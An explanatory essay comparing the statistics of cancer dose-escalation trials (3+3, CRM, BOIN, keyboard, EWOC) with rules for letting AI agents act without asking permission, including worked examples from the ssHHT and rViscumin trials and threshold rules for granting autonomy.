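# Dose-escalation trial statistics and AI agents that ask permission to explore

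## What dose-escalation trials and permission-seeking agents have in common

In a dose-escalation trial, doctors give a new drug to small groups of people, starting with a low dose and raising it in steps, to learn how much people can tolerate. A drug's first trial in humans usually takes this form. A permission-seeking agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on its own but can ask a person for permission before acting. People who run such agents often let them do more without asking as they build a track record, which resembles raising a dose.

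In both dose-escalation trials and exploration by AI agents, nobody knows beforehand where the safe steps end, and some of the evidence comes only from taking a step that may do harm. Statisticians have worked on the medical problem for more than thirty years, and they can estimate how often a given trial design overdoses patients and how often it finds the right dose. Research on AI agents has produced theorems about idealised agents and rules of thumb for working ones, but much less in between. How useful the medical methods can be for AI agents depends on how closely the two problems match.

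### A first-in-human cancer trial

Most drugs are first tested in healthy volunteers, but cancer drugs are often too toxic for that. Saxena, Rubens and colleagues (2022), in *A Brief Overview of Adaptive Designs for Phase I Cancer Trials*, explain that investigators instead test them in patients whose cancer has not responded to standard treatment. These trials have no comparison group, and they are small because such patients are rare. Lee (2026), in *Learning the Maximum Tolerated Dose for Continuous Toxicity via Monotone Bayesian Trees*, puts the usual enrolment at roughly 30 to 50 patients.

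Before the trial starts, physicians fix a list of doses in increasing order. *On Multi-Armed Bandit Designs for Dose-Finding Trials* (Aziz, Kaufmann and Riviere, 2019) says there are usually between three and ten. Physicians also specify which side effects are severe enough to count against raising the dose. These are called dose-limiting toxicities (DLTs), and the standard design records only whether each patient had one. Finally, physicians choose a target toxicity rate, θ, which is the share of patients with a DLT that the trial will accept. *Continual Reassessment and Related Dose-Finding Designs* (O'Quigley and Conaway, 2010) gives 0.2, 0.25 and 0.33 as common values.

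The maximum tolerated dose (MTD) is the dose whose DLT probability is equal or closest to θ. Suppose a trial has five doses with true DLT probabilities of 0.03, 0.08, 0.16, 0.28 and 0.45, and θ is 0.30. The fourth dose is the MTD, and the fifth is an overdose, whether or not it harms the patient who receives it. The investigators don't know these probabilities, but they assume that the probability rises with the dose. O'Quigley and Conaway justify this assumption with a simple model in which each patient has a threshold dose and suffers a DLT at that dose or any higher one, but not at lower doses. The DLT probability at a given dose is then the share of people whose threshold is at or below that dose, which cannot fall as the dose rises.

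The trial runs in a loop. A cohort of patients, often three, receives the same dose. The investigators watch for DLTs, and a review committee then decides whether to raise, keep or lower the dose for the next cohort, or stop the trial. Some designs base this decision on a fixed rule about the latest patients, while others fit a curve to the results of everyone so far. O'Quigley and Conaway observe that while the curve is unknown, some patients will inevitably receive too much and others too little to benefit.

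The MTD matters less than it once did. Aziz and colleagues describe newer drugs that target particular molecules in a tumour. The benefit of these drugs can level off while toxicity is still low, so the highest tolerable dose may not be the best one. Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *TrialDesignBench* that regulatory and methodological changes have made many older designs obsolete, and they single out Project Optimus, a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) initiative. Trials still have to limit harm as they raise the dose, whichever dose they are looking for.

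### Agents that learn by acting

Much of machine learning works by trial and error. An agent sees a situation, picks an action, receives a payoff and adjusts. Theorists often judge such an agent by its regret, the gap between its total payoff and what some reference policy would have received. A typical guarantee is that average regret per step shrinks towards zero over time.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, point out that an algorithm can meet this guarantee by trying more or less every kind of behaviour and keeping what works, so long as no single mistake does too much harm. Theorists usually secure that condition by assuming that actions have no permanent effect on the environment, or that someone resets the agent at the start of each episode. If an agent deletes a database that has no backup, a reset can't restore it. Plaut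 and colleagues use the word catastrophe for any irreparable harm, including fairly local cases such as a serious medical error or the crash of a robotic vehicle.

Irreparable harm also means that payoffs should be multiplied instead of averaged. In their model, the payoff at each step is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet. The product of these payoffs is the probability of avoiding catastrophe for the whole run. An agent with a 99.9% chance of avoiding catastrophe at every step has a high average payoff, but its chance of avoiding catastrophe for 1,000 steps is 0.999 to the power 1,000, or about 37%.

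An agent that learns only by trying things cannot avoid this problem, because it cannot tell whether an untried action is harmless or disastrous. One way around the problem is for the agent to ask an overseer, which is the person, committee or system that can approve, refuse or replace its action. Each such request is a query. In Plaut and colleagues' model, the overseer is a mentor who responds to a query by showing what they would do in the same situation. The agent gets the result of the mentor's action for that step and learns something about a dangerous choice without having made it.

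Working software asks permission more simply: the agent proposes an action and a person says yes or no. In *The Oversight Game*, a 2025 paper on balancing an agent's safety and autonomy, the prompt tells a language model to choose at each step between acting and asking. It should ask when the task is ambiguous, the action could be risky or irreversible, or the user's meaning is unclear. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which the software blocks some actions, allows low-risk ones, and sends the rest to a human, depending on whether an action can be undone and how much damage it could do. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has five permission settings of this general kind, ranging from one that asks the user about everything dangerous to one with no checks. The 2026 paper warns that asking too often causes approval fatigue,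 in which users start to click "approve" by reflex.

A permission level is one step on a ladder of increasingly risky kinds of action that an agent may take without asking. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats autonomy as a design decision that a developer can make independently of the agent's capability. This separation is a large part of why the comparison with a dose is plausible. An operator can let a capable agent take only low-risk actions without asking, just as a doctor can give a small dose of a strong drug.

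### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Many of the trial designs, and a few of the rules for agents, use Bayesian updating. It starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution over the possible values of an unknown quantity before the data come in. The likelihood is the probability of the observed data under each of those values. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood, and rescaling so that the total is 1, gives the posterior, which is the distribution updated with the data.

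Suppose three patients receive a dose with an unknown DLT probability p, and one of them has a DLT. The simplest design in Aziz and colleagues starts with a uniform prior, under which every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. The likelihood of one DLT in three patients is 3p(1−p)². This is 0.24 if p is 0.1, 0.44 if p is 0.3, and 0.29 if p is 0.6, so the result fits a rate near 0.3 best but is also consistent with much lower and much higher rates. The posterior is a Beta distribution with parameters 2 and 3. In general, if the prior is uniform and S of N patients have DLTs, the posterior is a Beta distribution with parameters S+1 and N−S+1.

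With θ at 0.30, the posterior probability that p is above 0.30 is 0.65 after one toxicity in three patients, only slightly below the prior probability of 0.70. It would have fallen to 0.24 with no toxicities and risen to 0.92 with two. In overdose control, one of the main families of trial design, the next patient's dose is chosen so that a probability of this kind does not exceed a limit called the feasibility bound.

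The example also shows how much the prior matters when data are scarce. A uniform prior gives a 70% chance that the dose is too toxic before anyone has taken it, which is far too pessimistic for a low starting dose. It also treats each dose separately. Practical designs mostly use priors or curves that link the doses, so that a result with no toxicity at one dose is also evidence that lower doses are safe.

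### How the parts correspond

| In the trial | For the agent | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Dose | Permission level | Doses have a natural order; someone has to rank the levels |
| Patient | Attempted action | Patients are separate people; one agent's actions share its faults |
| DLT | Harm from an action | A trial expects some DLTs; some harms from agents are beyond repair |
| Review committee | Overseer | The committee decides between cohorts; the overseer can rule on a single action |

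The first row matters most. A trial's inferences about an untried dose depend almost entirely on the assumption that more drug means more toxicity. For an agent, whether sending an email is riskier than editing a file depends on the email and the file. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends keeping a separate record of approvals and outcomes for each class of action, on the grounds that different classes carry different risks. If that is right, a clean record in one class of action is weaker evidence about the next than a clean record at one dose would be in a trial.

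### Where the two problems differ

Trials accept a DLT rate of 20 to 35%. At θ = 0.25, if 40 patients all received exactly the target dose, ten would be expected to have a DLT. The justification is specific to cancer, where the benefit and toxicity of drugs that kill cells tend to rise together. O'Quigley and Conaway remark that a dose with no toxic side effects would probably have no therapeutic effect. The patient who bears the risk may also benefit from it. When an agent changes a customer database, the people at risk have no comparable benefit to gain, and at 1,000 actions a day a 25% harm rate would mean 250 harms a day.

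The formulas still work with a small θ, but small cohorts then provide very little evidence. If the true rate is 25%, three clean results in a row have a probability of 42%, so seeing them is at least mild evidence that the rate is lower. If the true rate is 2%, that probability is 94%. For some actions, no positive θ is acceptable. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (Taneja and Weber, 2026) sorts an agent's commands into 33 classes and bars 13 of them, including destructive commands and access to credentials, from ever running unattended, because a clean record does not make an irreversible action reversible.

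A drug also stays the same throughout a trial, so the first patient's result still counts when the thirtieth is treated. An agent may change from one week to the next. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) lists possible changes, including a new model, prompt, tool, stored memory or learned skill, and adds that permission can become inappropriate even when the agent stays the same, because its surroundings have changed. Earlier results can therefore stop being valid evidence. Even without any change, repeated actions by one agent on one resource tend to succeed or fail together, so a hundred of them provide less information than a hundred patients would.

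The remaining difference favours the agent, which can ask before any harm occurs. An overseer can refuse a proposed command, and only a little time is lost. A doctor has no one to ask how a patient's body would respond, and Losalka and Scarlett (2022), in *Benefits of Monotonicity in Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes*, note that a drug dose may be impossible to change once it is given.

Asking permission does distort the data, though. If a reviewer catches the bad proposals, the actions that go ahead will look safe, and Taneja and Weber concede that such a record may be evidence about the reviewer and not about the agent. They know of no way to work out from the approval record alone how often the agent would fail without the reviewer, which is what the operator needs to know. Trials have no close counterpart to this problem, since nobody intervenes between the dose and the patient's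 response.

### The status of the comparison

As of December 2026, a literature search found no published work that directly applies a dose-escalation design as a rule for what an AI agent may do without asking permission. The comparison is an analogy. A theorem about overdose control is proved for doses and patients under stated assumptions, and each assumption must be justified separately for permission levels before the result applies to them.

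The mathematics of the two fields already overlaps. Lee writes an overdose-control trial as a reinforcement-learning problem, in which the agent is the dose-selection policy, its action is the next cohort's dose, and the patients' responses are the environment. But this "agent" is the trial's own rule and has no one to ask for permission. Losalka and Scarlett come closer to a common theory. Their algorithm explores an unknown function that can only rise with a "safety variable", and they give a drug's dose and a robot's speed as examples. Ideas have mostly moved from machine learning into medicine. Aziz and colleagues adapt an algorithm for repeated choice under uncertainty to find the MTD, and *Learning for Dose Allocation in Adaptive Clinical Trials with Safety Constraints* (2020) draws on work about safe exploration. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell compare drugs with AI at the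 level of government approval for whole products, and find several areas where the fit is weak.

Permission ladders for agents have developed without trial statistics. *AI-Augmented CI/CD Pipelines* (2025), on software deployment, moves an agent from needing approval to narrow autonomy once 90% of its proposals over 50 actions match what humans approve. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) promotes an agent one skill at a time, when reviewers rarely correct it, correct it less often than before, and a human approves the promotion. Demotion is automatic. *SAFEFLOW* (2025) does use a uniform prior and a Beta posterior, as in the three-patient example, to update its trust in parts of an agent system from their last 100 operations.

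Taneja and Weber give the rule closest to those used in trials. The operator sets a tolerable failure rate ε for a class of action, and the agent may act unattended after N clean approvals in a row, where N is the smallest number for which (1−ε)^N is at most 0.05. An agent that failed at rate ε would have at most a 5% chance of producing such a run. For ε = 5%, N is 59. Ten clean approvals, a common rule of thumb, cannot exclude a failure rate of 25.9%, which is about what a cancer trial accepts at its target dose. A Bayesian analysis with a uniform prior gives nearly the same result, with a 4.6% posterior probability that the failure rate exceeds 5% after 59 clean approvals. But the rule treats each class of action separately and resets the count to zero whenever the reviewer rejects a proposal. Dose-escalation designs keep bad results in the calculation, and model-based designs also use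 results from one dose to judge the next.

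## How a trial chooses the next dose

Dose-escalation designs differ mostly in how much of a trial's past data they use for each decision. The most common one, 3+3, uses only the results from patients at the current dose. The continual reassessment method (CRM) fits a curve to the results of everyone treated so far. Interval designs, such as BOIN and keyboard, compare the DLT rate at the current dose with limits that statisticians calculate before the trial starts.

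### The 3+3 rule

A 3+3 trial needs no calculation while it runs. *How to design a dose-finding study using the continual reassessment method* (Wheeler, Mander and colleagues, 2019) describes the rule, in which investigators treat three patients at a dose and count the dose-limiting toxicities (DLTs).

- If there are none, the next three patients receive the next higher dose.
- If there is one, three more patients receive the same dose. The trial moves up only if none of these three has a DLT, which makes one in six overall.
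- If two or more patients at a dose have DLTs, whether among the first three or all six, escalation stops and the dose below becomes the MTD.

*Phase I clinical trial designs in oncology* (Li, Zhou and Yan, 2024) includes a further check. If only three patients have received that lower dose, three more receive it, and it becomes the MTD only if at most one of the six has a DLT.

The rule is simple enough to work out how often it lets a dose through. Suppose the true DLT rate at a dose is p. The trial can move past that dose in two ways. All three patients may be free of DLTs, which has probability (1−p)³. Or exactly one of the three has a DLT, with probability 3p(1−p)², and then the three extra patients are all free of them, with probability (1−p)³. The chance of escalating is therefore

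(1−p)³ + 3p(1−p)² × (1−p)³

| True DLT rate p | No DLT in three | One DLT, then none in three more | Chance of escalating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.729 | 0.177 | 0.91 |
| 0.3 | 0.343 | 0.151 | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.047 | 0.17 |

About one time in six, a trial still escalates past a dose that causes a DLT in half of all patients. It also stops about one time in eleven at a dose with a DLT rate of only 10%, and it has to get past several such doses to reach a useful one.

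Saxena and colleagues use the same expression to find the chance that a trial selects a particular dose: it must pass every dose up to and including that one, then fail at the next. Take the five doses from the earlier example, with true DLT rates of 0.03, 0.08, 0.16, 0.28 and 0.45. The chances of passing them are 0.990, 0.937, 0.793, 0.536 and 0.234. The trial selects the fourth dose, the true MTD, with probability 0.990 × 0.937 × 0.793 × 0.536 × (1 − 0.234), or about 0.30. It selects the third dose slightly more often, with probability 0.34, although the DLT rate there is only 0.16. (These figures leave out the extra check at the lower dose.)

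θ appears nowhere in the rule. Investigators who would accept DLTs in 20% of patients and investigators who would accept 33% would run identical trials. Wheeler and colleagues object that the selected dose can therefore have a DLT rate far from what the clinicians would consider acceptable.

The rule also doesn't use results from lower doses once the trial has passed them. Two trials might each have one DLT in the first three patients at the fourth dose. In one trial, none of the nine patients at the lower doses had a DLT. In the other, each lower dose produced one DLT in six patients. Most doctors would be more worried about the second trial, but under 3+3 both would treat three more patients at the fourth dose.

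### The continual reassessment method

John O'Quigley, Margaret Pepe and Lloyd Fisher introduced the CRM in 1990. O'Quigley and Conaway say it aims to give each patient the dose that the investigators would name as the MTD if the trial ended then. The investigators therefore need to estimate the DLT probability at every dose, including doses that nobody has yet received.

Statisticians start with an initial guess of the DLT probability at each dose, a list called the skeleton. They then choose a curve that rises with the dose and has one adjustable number, a, and set a prior for a. After each cohort they update the prior, recalculate the DLT probability at every dose, and recommend the dose whose probability is nearest the target, θ.

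Wheeler and colleagues give the details of a real example, a trial of the leukaemia drug ssHHT. It had five doses, from 0.5 to 6 mg/m² a day, and θ was 0.33. The initial guesses were 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.33 and 0.50, based on Chinese data on a related form of the drug. The curve was

DLT probability at dose i = e^(3 + a·dᵢ) / (1 + e^(3 + a·dᵢ))

Here dᵢ is a label for the dose, not the dose in milligrams. The statisticians set the labels so that a = 1 reproduces the initial guesses exactly. The labels range from −5.94 for the lowest dose to −3.00 for the highest. Because they are negative, a larger a means the drug is safer at every dose. The prior for a was an exponential distribution with a mean of 1.

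The first three patients received 0.5 mg/m² and none had a DLT. If a were 0.6, the DLT probability at the lowest dose would be 0.36, and the probability that none of three patients had a DLT would be only 0.26. That probability would be 0.86 if a were 1 and almost 1 if a were 1.6. Updating the prior with these likelihoods raises the average value of a from 1 to about 1.70. Putting 1.70 into the curve gives the new estimates of the DLT probability at each dose.

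| Dose (mg/m² a day) | Initial guess | After 0 DLTs in 3 at 0.5 mg | After 1 DLT in 3 at 3 mg | End of trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05 | under 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.10 | under 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.03 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.55 | 0.53 |

The two middle columns are recalculated from the trial's published settings. The same calculation on the full data reproduces the published estimates in the last column.

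After the first cohort of three patients, all treated at the lowest dose of 0.5 mg/m², the estimate nearest 0.33 was the 0.11 at the top dose of 6 mg/m². The model's recommended next dose was therefore 6 mg/m², a twelvefold increase. The investigators refused and gave the next cohort 3 mg/m². The model used a prior that, according to O'Quigley and Conaway, the 1990 paper had suggested as satisfactory for fairly simple trials with no more than six doses. Many later trials forbid skipping an untested dose.

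One of the three patients at 3 mg/m² had a DLT. That result made high values of a much less plausible, and the average fell to 0.93. The estimate for 5 mg/m² was 0.39, the closest to 0.33, so the next cohort received that dose. Twelve patients eventually received it, and four of them had DLTs. The investigators stopped after 18 patients, under a rule that ended the trial once another cohort would barely change the estimate. They chose 5 mg/m² as the MTD.

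Small choices in the set-up can change a recommendation. Some trials pick the dose whose estimate is nearest θ without going above it, which would have kept the third cohort at 3 mg/m². Trials can also turn the posterior into estimates in two ways. The calculation above reads the curve at the average value of a, as the 1990 version did to save computing time. O'Quigley and Conaway instead average the curve over all values of a. For the third cohort, this gives 0.25 at 3 mg/m² and 0.41 at 5 mg/m², so the higher dose would still have been nearest to 0.33, but by less than 0.01.

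A curve with two adjustable numbers can fit a wider range of shapes than a curve with one. Wheeler and colleagues report that the two-number curve tends to describe the whole relationship between dose and toxicity better but takes longer to reach the maximum tolerated dose (MTD), while the one-number curve usually raises the dose faster and puts patients at higher risk of dose-limiting toxicities (DLTs).

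### Interval designs

BOIN, short for Bayesian optimal interval, gets by with one fraction and two fixed limits. The investigators choose θ, a lower rate φ₁ at which a dose would be clearly too weak, and a higher rate φ₂ at which it would be clearly too toxic. Ananthakrishnan, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *An overview of the BOIN design and its current extensions*, give the recommended defaults as 0.6θ and 1.4θ. With θ at 0.30, these are 0.18 and 0.42. The limit for raising the dose is

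λₑ = log[(1−φ₁)/(1−θ)] ÷ log[θ(1−φ₁)/(φ₁(1−θ))]

and the limit for lowering it is

λ_d = log[(1−θ)/(1−φ₂)] ÷ log[φ₂(1−θ)/(θ(1−φ₂))]

*Improving Maximum Tolerated Dose Selection in Model‐Assisted Designs for Phase I Trials* explains that the design compares three hypotheses about the current dose, and that its limits minimise the probability of a wrong move. The hypotheses are that the true DLT rate is φ₁, θ or φ₂. λₑ is the observed DLT rate at which the data fit φ₁ and θ equally well. Below it, φ₁ fits better and the dose goes up. λ_d is the observed rate at which the data fit θ and φ₂ equally well. If the three hypotheses start out equally probable, the number of patients cancels out of the formulas, so the same limits apply to three patients and to thirty.

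For θ = 0.30 the limits are about 0.24 and 0.36. The investigators divide the number of DLTs at the current dose by the number of patients who have received it. They raise the dose if the result is at or below 0.24, lower it if the result is above 0.36, and otherwise stay. They can print every decision in advance:

| Patients at this dose | DLTs: raise | DLTs: stay | DLTs: lower | DLTs: lower and drop the dose |
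|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 6 | 0–1 | 2 | 3 | 4 or more |
| 9 | 0–2 | 3 | 4 | 5 or more |
| 12 | 0–2 | 3–4 | 5–6 | 7 or more |

The last column comes from a separate safety rule. Once at least three patients have received a dose, the investigators calculate the posterior probability that its true DLT rate is above θ, starting from a uniform prior. If this probability exceeds 0.95, they drop that dose and every higher one for the rest of the trial. Two DLTs in three patients give the 0.92 calculated earlier, so the trial moves to a lower dose but may return to the current one later. Three DLTs in three patients give 0.99, so the investigators drop the dose permanently. If they drop the lowest dose, the trial ends without an MTD. The rule protects against very toxic doses and is much looser than the limit in escalation with overdose control (EWOC).

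With θ at 0.30, BOIN and 3+3 make the same decision after the first three patients at a dose, except that 3+3 permanently stops escalating after two DLTs. Both also escalate after one DLT in six patients. After two in six, a 3+3 trial stops and selects the dose below, while a BOIN trial treats another cohort at the same dose and may then go up, stay or come down.

The keyboard design reaches similar decisions by a different method. *Application of Multi-Armed Bandits to Model-assisted designs for Dose-Finding Clinical Trials* (Kojima, 2022) describes how the design divides the possible DLT rates into "keys" 0.1 wide, with θ in the middle of the target key. For θ = 0.30, the target key runs from 0.25 to 0.35. After each cohort, statisticians find the key with the highest posterior probability. They raise the dose if that key is below the target key and lower it if it is above. With one DLT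 in three patients and a uniform prior, the target key has a posterior probability of 0.175 and the next key up has 0.172. The trial therefore stays at the same dose, though the small margin shows how little can be concluded from three patients.

Giving the keys equal width can change the dose decision. An older design, the modified toxicity probability interval (mTPI), uses three intervals, for doses that are too low, about right and too high. Saxena and colleagues explain that because these intervals have different widths, the design divides each one's posterior probability by its width and acts on the interval with the highest result. Suppose three of six patients have DLTs and θ is 0.30. The posterior probability that the true rate is above 0.35 is 0.80, and dividing by that interval's width of 0.65 gives 1.23. The interval from 0.25 to 0.35 has a posterior probability of only 0.13, but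 dividing by its width of 0.1 gives 1.29. The mTPI trial therefore stays at a dose where half the patients have had DLTs. A keyboard trial would lower the dose, because the most probable key is the one around 0.5.

### How far one dose counts towards another

In the second cohort of the ssHHT trial, one of three patients had a DLT at 3 mg/m², and θ was 0.33. The 3+3 design would have given three more patients the same dose. BOIN would also have kept the next cohort there, because the observed rate fell between its limits of about 0.26 and 0.39. Only the CRM moved up to 5 mg/m², because it also used the absence of DLTs at the lowest dose and the initial guess that the rate at 3 mg/m² was 0.15. Four of twelve patients had DLTs at 5 mg/m², so the move looks justified in hindsight. But one cohort earlier, the same borrowing between doses had led the CRM to recommend jumping to 6 mg/m².

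Under the CRM, an early result can affect dosing much later, as it did in a trial of the cancer drug rViscumin that Wheeler and colleagues also describe. The trial used a version without a prior, which cannot produce an estimate until at least one patient has had a DLT and at least one has not. The first ten patients therefore each received a higher dose than the one before, and none had a DLT. The eleventh had one at 4,000 ng/kg, and the model guided the choice of dose from then on. After patient 26 had a DLT at 4,800 ng/kg, the safety committee reviewed the data and decided that patient 11's reaction should not have counted, because it had resolved the same day. The revised estimate of the DLT probability at 5,600 ng/kg was 21%, close to the target of 20%, and patient 27 received that dose. The dose rose directly after a DLT, partly because of a correction to a result from fifteen patients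 earlier. Under 3+3, correcting a result at a dose the trial was no longer using would not affect the next decision.

BOIN uses results from other doses much less. It bases each decision mostly on everyone who has received the current dose, including patients treated before the trial left that dose and returned to it. The safety rule is one exception, because dropping a dose also drops every higher one. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues add that results at neighbouring doses matter indirectly, because they determine whether the trial reaches the current dose.

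When a BOIN trial ends, the investigators combine results across doses to choose the MTD. They use isotonic regression, which pools neighbouring doses wherever the observed DLT rate falls as the dose rises. If two of six patients had DLTs at one dose and two of nine at the next, the raw rates would be 0.33 and 0.22, which contradicts the assumption that toxicity rises with dose. Pooling gives both doses a rate of 4 in 15, or 0.27. The MTD is then the dose with the smoothed rate closest to θ. Slides from the Forum for Collaborative Research include an example in which both BOIN and the 3+3 rule give imprecise estimates. BOIN selects the fourth dose, with an estimated DLT rate of 29.4% and a confidence interval from 10% to 56%. The 3+3 rule selects the third, with an estimate of 20% and an even wider interval, from 0.5% to 72%.

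A design can also borrow information between doses throughout a trial without assuming a particular curve. *Balancing the effective sample size in prior across different doses* (Xu, Bi and colleagues, 2025) studies a design that relies only on the order of the doses. It counts a patient who has a DLT at one dose as also having one at every higher dose, and a patient who has no DLT as also having none at every lower dose. So if one of three patients has a DLT at the third dose, each lower dose gains two imaginary patients without DLTs, and each higher dose gains one with a DLT. Three patients without DLTs at the lowest dose would leave the estimates for all the higher doses unchanged, whereas under the CRM the same three patients made the top dose of ssHHT look safe.

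With this more cautious borrowing, the imaginary patients accumulate fastest at the lowest and highest doses, so the estimates there look better supported than they are, and the trial can settle on a dose that is too low or too high. Xu and colleagues rescale the numbers after each cohort so that every dose carries the same weight of evidence. In their simulations this usually helped, but it made the choice of dose slightly less accurate when the drug was very toxic.

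### Which designs trials use

Riviere, Andrillon and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Early‐Stage Oncology Clinical Trial Designs in the Era of Project Optimus*, reviewed 722 methodological papers and found that model-based designs like the CRM made up more than 60% of the new designs proposed, while rule-based designs like 3+3 made up less than 10%. But in practice, AACR's *Key Considerations for Improving Dosage Optimization in Oncology* (2025) says that most first-in-human cancer trials still use 3+3, which dates from the 1940s and was formalized in the 1980s.

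The surveys show a change, although they count different things. *Evolving or immutable* covers solid-tumour trials that enrolled patients between 2010 and 2020. Of the 353 with dose escalation, 80.5% used 3+3 and one used BOIN. Li and colleagues found that about 74% of cancer trials published from 2020 to 2022 used 3+3 and about 10% used model-based designs.

The most recent figures are very different. Riviere and colleagues cite a review of industry-sponsored protocols from 2021 to 2024 in which 40% used 3+3 and 32% used BOIN. Vivek Subbiah, who co-wrote that review, says in OncoDaily's *Impact of FDA Project Optimus Guidance on Design of Early-Phase Clinical Trials* (2025) that it covered 367 trials and that the share of Bayesian designs rose from 48% to 75%. Timing probably explains part of the difference from the earlier figures, since a trial published in 2021 may have chosen its design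 years before. But Riviere and colleagues also cite a review of protocols published between 2017 and 2023, which found model-based and interval designs in only 19%. BOIN seems to be spreading quickly among company-sponsored trials, but it is less certain that 3+3 is now a minority choice everywhere.

The CRM has been available since 1990, and simulations have repeatedly found it better than 3+3 at picking the right dose. Yet Wheeler and colleagues cite reviews in which model-based designs accounted for only 1.6% of trials published between 1991 and 2006, and 5.4% of those published between 2008 and 2014. They attribute the low uptake to a shortage of statistical expertise and usable software, and to clinicians' fear that they could not overrule the model, although the ssHHT investigators did overrule it. Li and colleagues add that many practitioners see model-based decisions as coming from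 a black box.

With BOIN, a doctor can check each decision against a printed table. The FDA also declared the design fit for purpose in 2021, before its use rose sharply, though Riviere and colleagues say the effect of that endorsement can't be separated from that of easy-to-use software.

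## How overdose control limits the risk of the next dose

When the CRM recommended jumping to 6 mg/m² in the ssHHT trial, the posterior probability that this dose exceeded the MTD was about 40% under the trial's own settings. The probability was about 12% for 3 mg/m², the dose the investigators gave instead.

Escalation with overdose control (EWOC) uses this probability to choose the dose. Before the trial, the investigators set a feasibility bound, α, often at 0.25. Each new patient receives the dose whose posterior probability of being an overdose equals α. *Cancer phase I clinical trials* (Babb, Rogatko and Zacks, 1998) introduced the design as a way to approach the MTD as fast as possible within that limit. In the ssHHT trial, a bound of 0.25 would have ruled out 6 mg/m² and made 5 mg/m² borderline.

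### From the curve to the next dose

EWOC assumes that the log-odds of a DLT rise in a straight line with the dose. The log-odds of a probability p, written logit(p), is the logarithm of p/(1−p). A straight line has an intercept and a slope, and few doctors have an opinion about either. Babb and colleagues therefore described the line by two other numbers: the MTD, written γ, and the DLT probability at the lowest dose, written ρ₀. The DLT probability is ρ₀ at the lowest dose, x_min, and θ at the MTD, so the line has to pass through both points:

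logit(DLT probability at dose x) = logit(ρ₀) + [logit(θ) − logit(ρ₀)] × (x − x_min) / (γ − x_min)

*Incoherent dose-escalation in phase I trials using the escalation with overdose control* (Wheeler, 2016) works through an example based on a trial in the 1998 paper. Patients with solid tumours received 5-fluorouracil, a chemotherapy drug, together with fixed doses of two other drugs. The 5-fluorouracil dose could range from 140 to 425 mg/m², and θ was one third. If the MTD is 300 mg/m² and ρ₀ is 0.08, the formula gives a DLT probability of 16% at 211 mg/m², 43% at 336 and 66% at 425.

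The prior treats every MTD between 140 and 425 as equally plausible, and likewise every ρ₀ between 0 and θ. (If ρ₀ were above θ, even the lowest dose would be an overdose.) After each patient, the statisticians update both numbers and average over ρ₀, which leaves a posterior distribution for the MTD alone. Let H(x) be the posterior probability that the MTD is below x, or in other words that x is an overdose. The next dose is

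x = H⁻¹(α)

which is the dose at which H equals α. Statisticians call it the α-quantile of the posterior.

The first patient receives 140 mg/m². If that patient has a DLT, the investigators suspend or stop the trial. If not, they have learned something about ρ₀ but nothing about the MTD, because the probability of a DLT at 140 mg/m² is ρ₀ whatever the MTD is. The MTD is still equally likely to be anywhere in the range, so the second dose is a quarter of the way up, at 140 + 0.25 × 285 ≈ 211 mg/m².

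The second patient's result does give information about the MTD. If ρ₀ is 0.08, the chance of a DLT at 211 mg/m² is 98% with an MTD of 160 mg/m² and 12% with an MTD of 400 mg/m². When the second patient has no DLT, the lowest MTD values therefore lose most of their probability, the α-quantile rises, and the third patient receives 243 mg/m².

### The price of an overdose

The choice of α implies a view about how much worse it is to give too much than too little. Suppose that a dose x below the MTD has a loss of α × (γ − x), and a dose above it has a loss of (1 − α) × (x − γ). Now consider raising the dose by 1 mg/m². With probability H(x) the dose was already too high, and the increase adds 1 − α to the loss. With probability 1 − H(x) it was too low, and the increase takes α off the loss. The expected change is

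(1 − α) × H(x) − α × [1 − H(x)] = H(x) − α

Raising the dose reduces the expected loss while H(x) is below α and increases it once H(x) is above α. The best dose is therefore the one where H(x) equals α, which is the EWOC dose.

At α = 0.25, each milligram above the MTD adds 0.75 to the loss and each milligram below it adds 0.25, so an overdose is three times as bad as an underdose of the same size. At α = 0.10 it is nine times as bad. At α = 0.50 they are equally bad, and the next dose is the posterior median. Tighiouart and Rogatko (2010), in *Dose Finding with Escalation with Overdose Control (EWOC) in Cancer Clinical Trials*, suggest that investigators could choose α by considering this ratio. They also stress that α, the accepted risk of an overdose, is a separate choice from θ, the accepted DLT rate at the MTD.

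Zacks, Rogatko and Babb (1998), in *Optimal Bayesian-feasible dose escalation for cancer phase I trials*, studied a simpler curve with one unknown number. They showed that EWOC has the smallest average underdose of all dosing schemes that keep the posterior probability of overdose within α. Its doses also converge to the true MTD as the number of patients grows, provided the curve is right and some technical conditions hold.

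The loss depends on the size of an overdose in milligrams, though, rather than on the toxicity that harms patients. Wheeler, Sweeting and Mander (2017), in *Toxicity‐dependent feasibility bounds for the escalation with overdose control approach*, simulate ten imaginary drugs. For one, a dose 50 mg/m² above the MTD raises the DLT probability from 33% to 84%, while for another, the same excess raises it only to 46%. The loss function assigns both overdoses the same loss.

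### What the bound guarantees

EWOC's guarantee applies only to the next patient. Given the prior, the dose-toxicity model and the data so far, that patient's dose has probability α of being above the MTD.

Descriptions of EWOC often make it sound stronger than it is. The following two claims, for example, are true only as averages over many imaginary drugs whose MTDs follow the prior. Diniz, Tighiouart and Rogatko (2017), in *Comparison between continuous and discrete doses using Escalation With Overdose Control*, say EWOC's defining property is that the expected proportion of patients treated above the MTD equals α. Dinart, Fraisse and colleagues (2020), in *GUIP1*, a paper on trial software, say that EWOC keeps this expected proportion from exceeding α.

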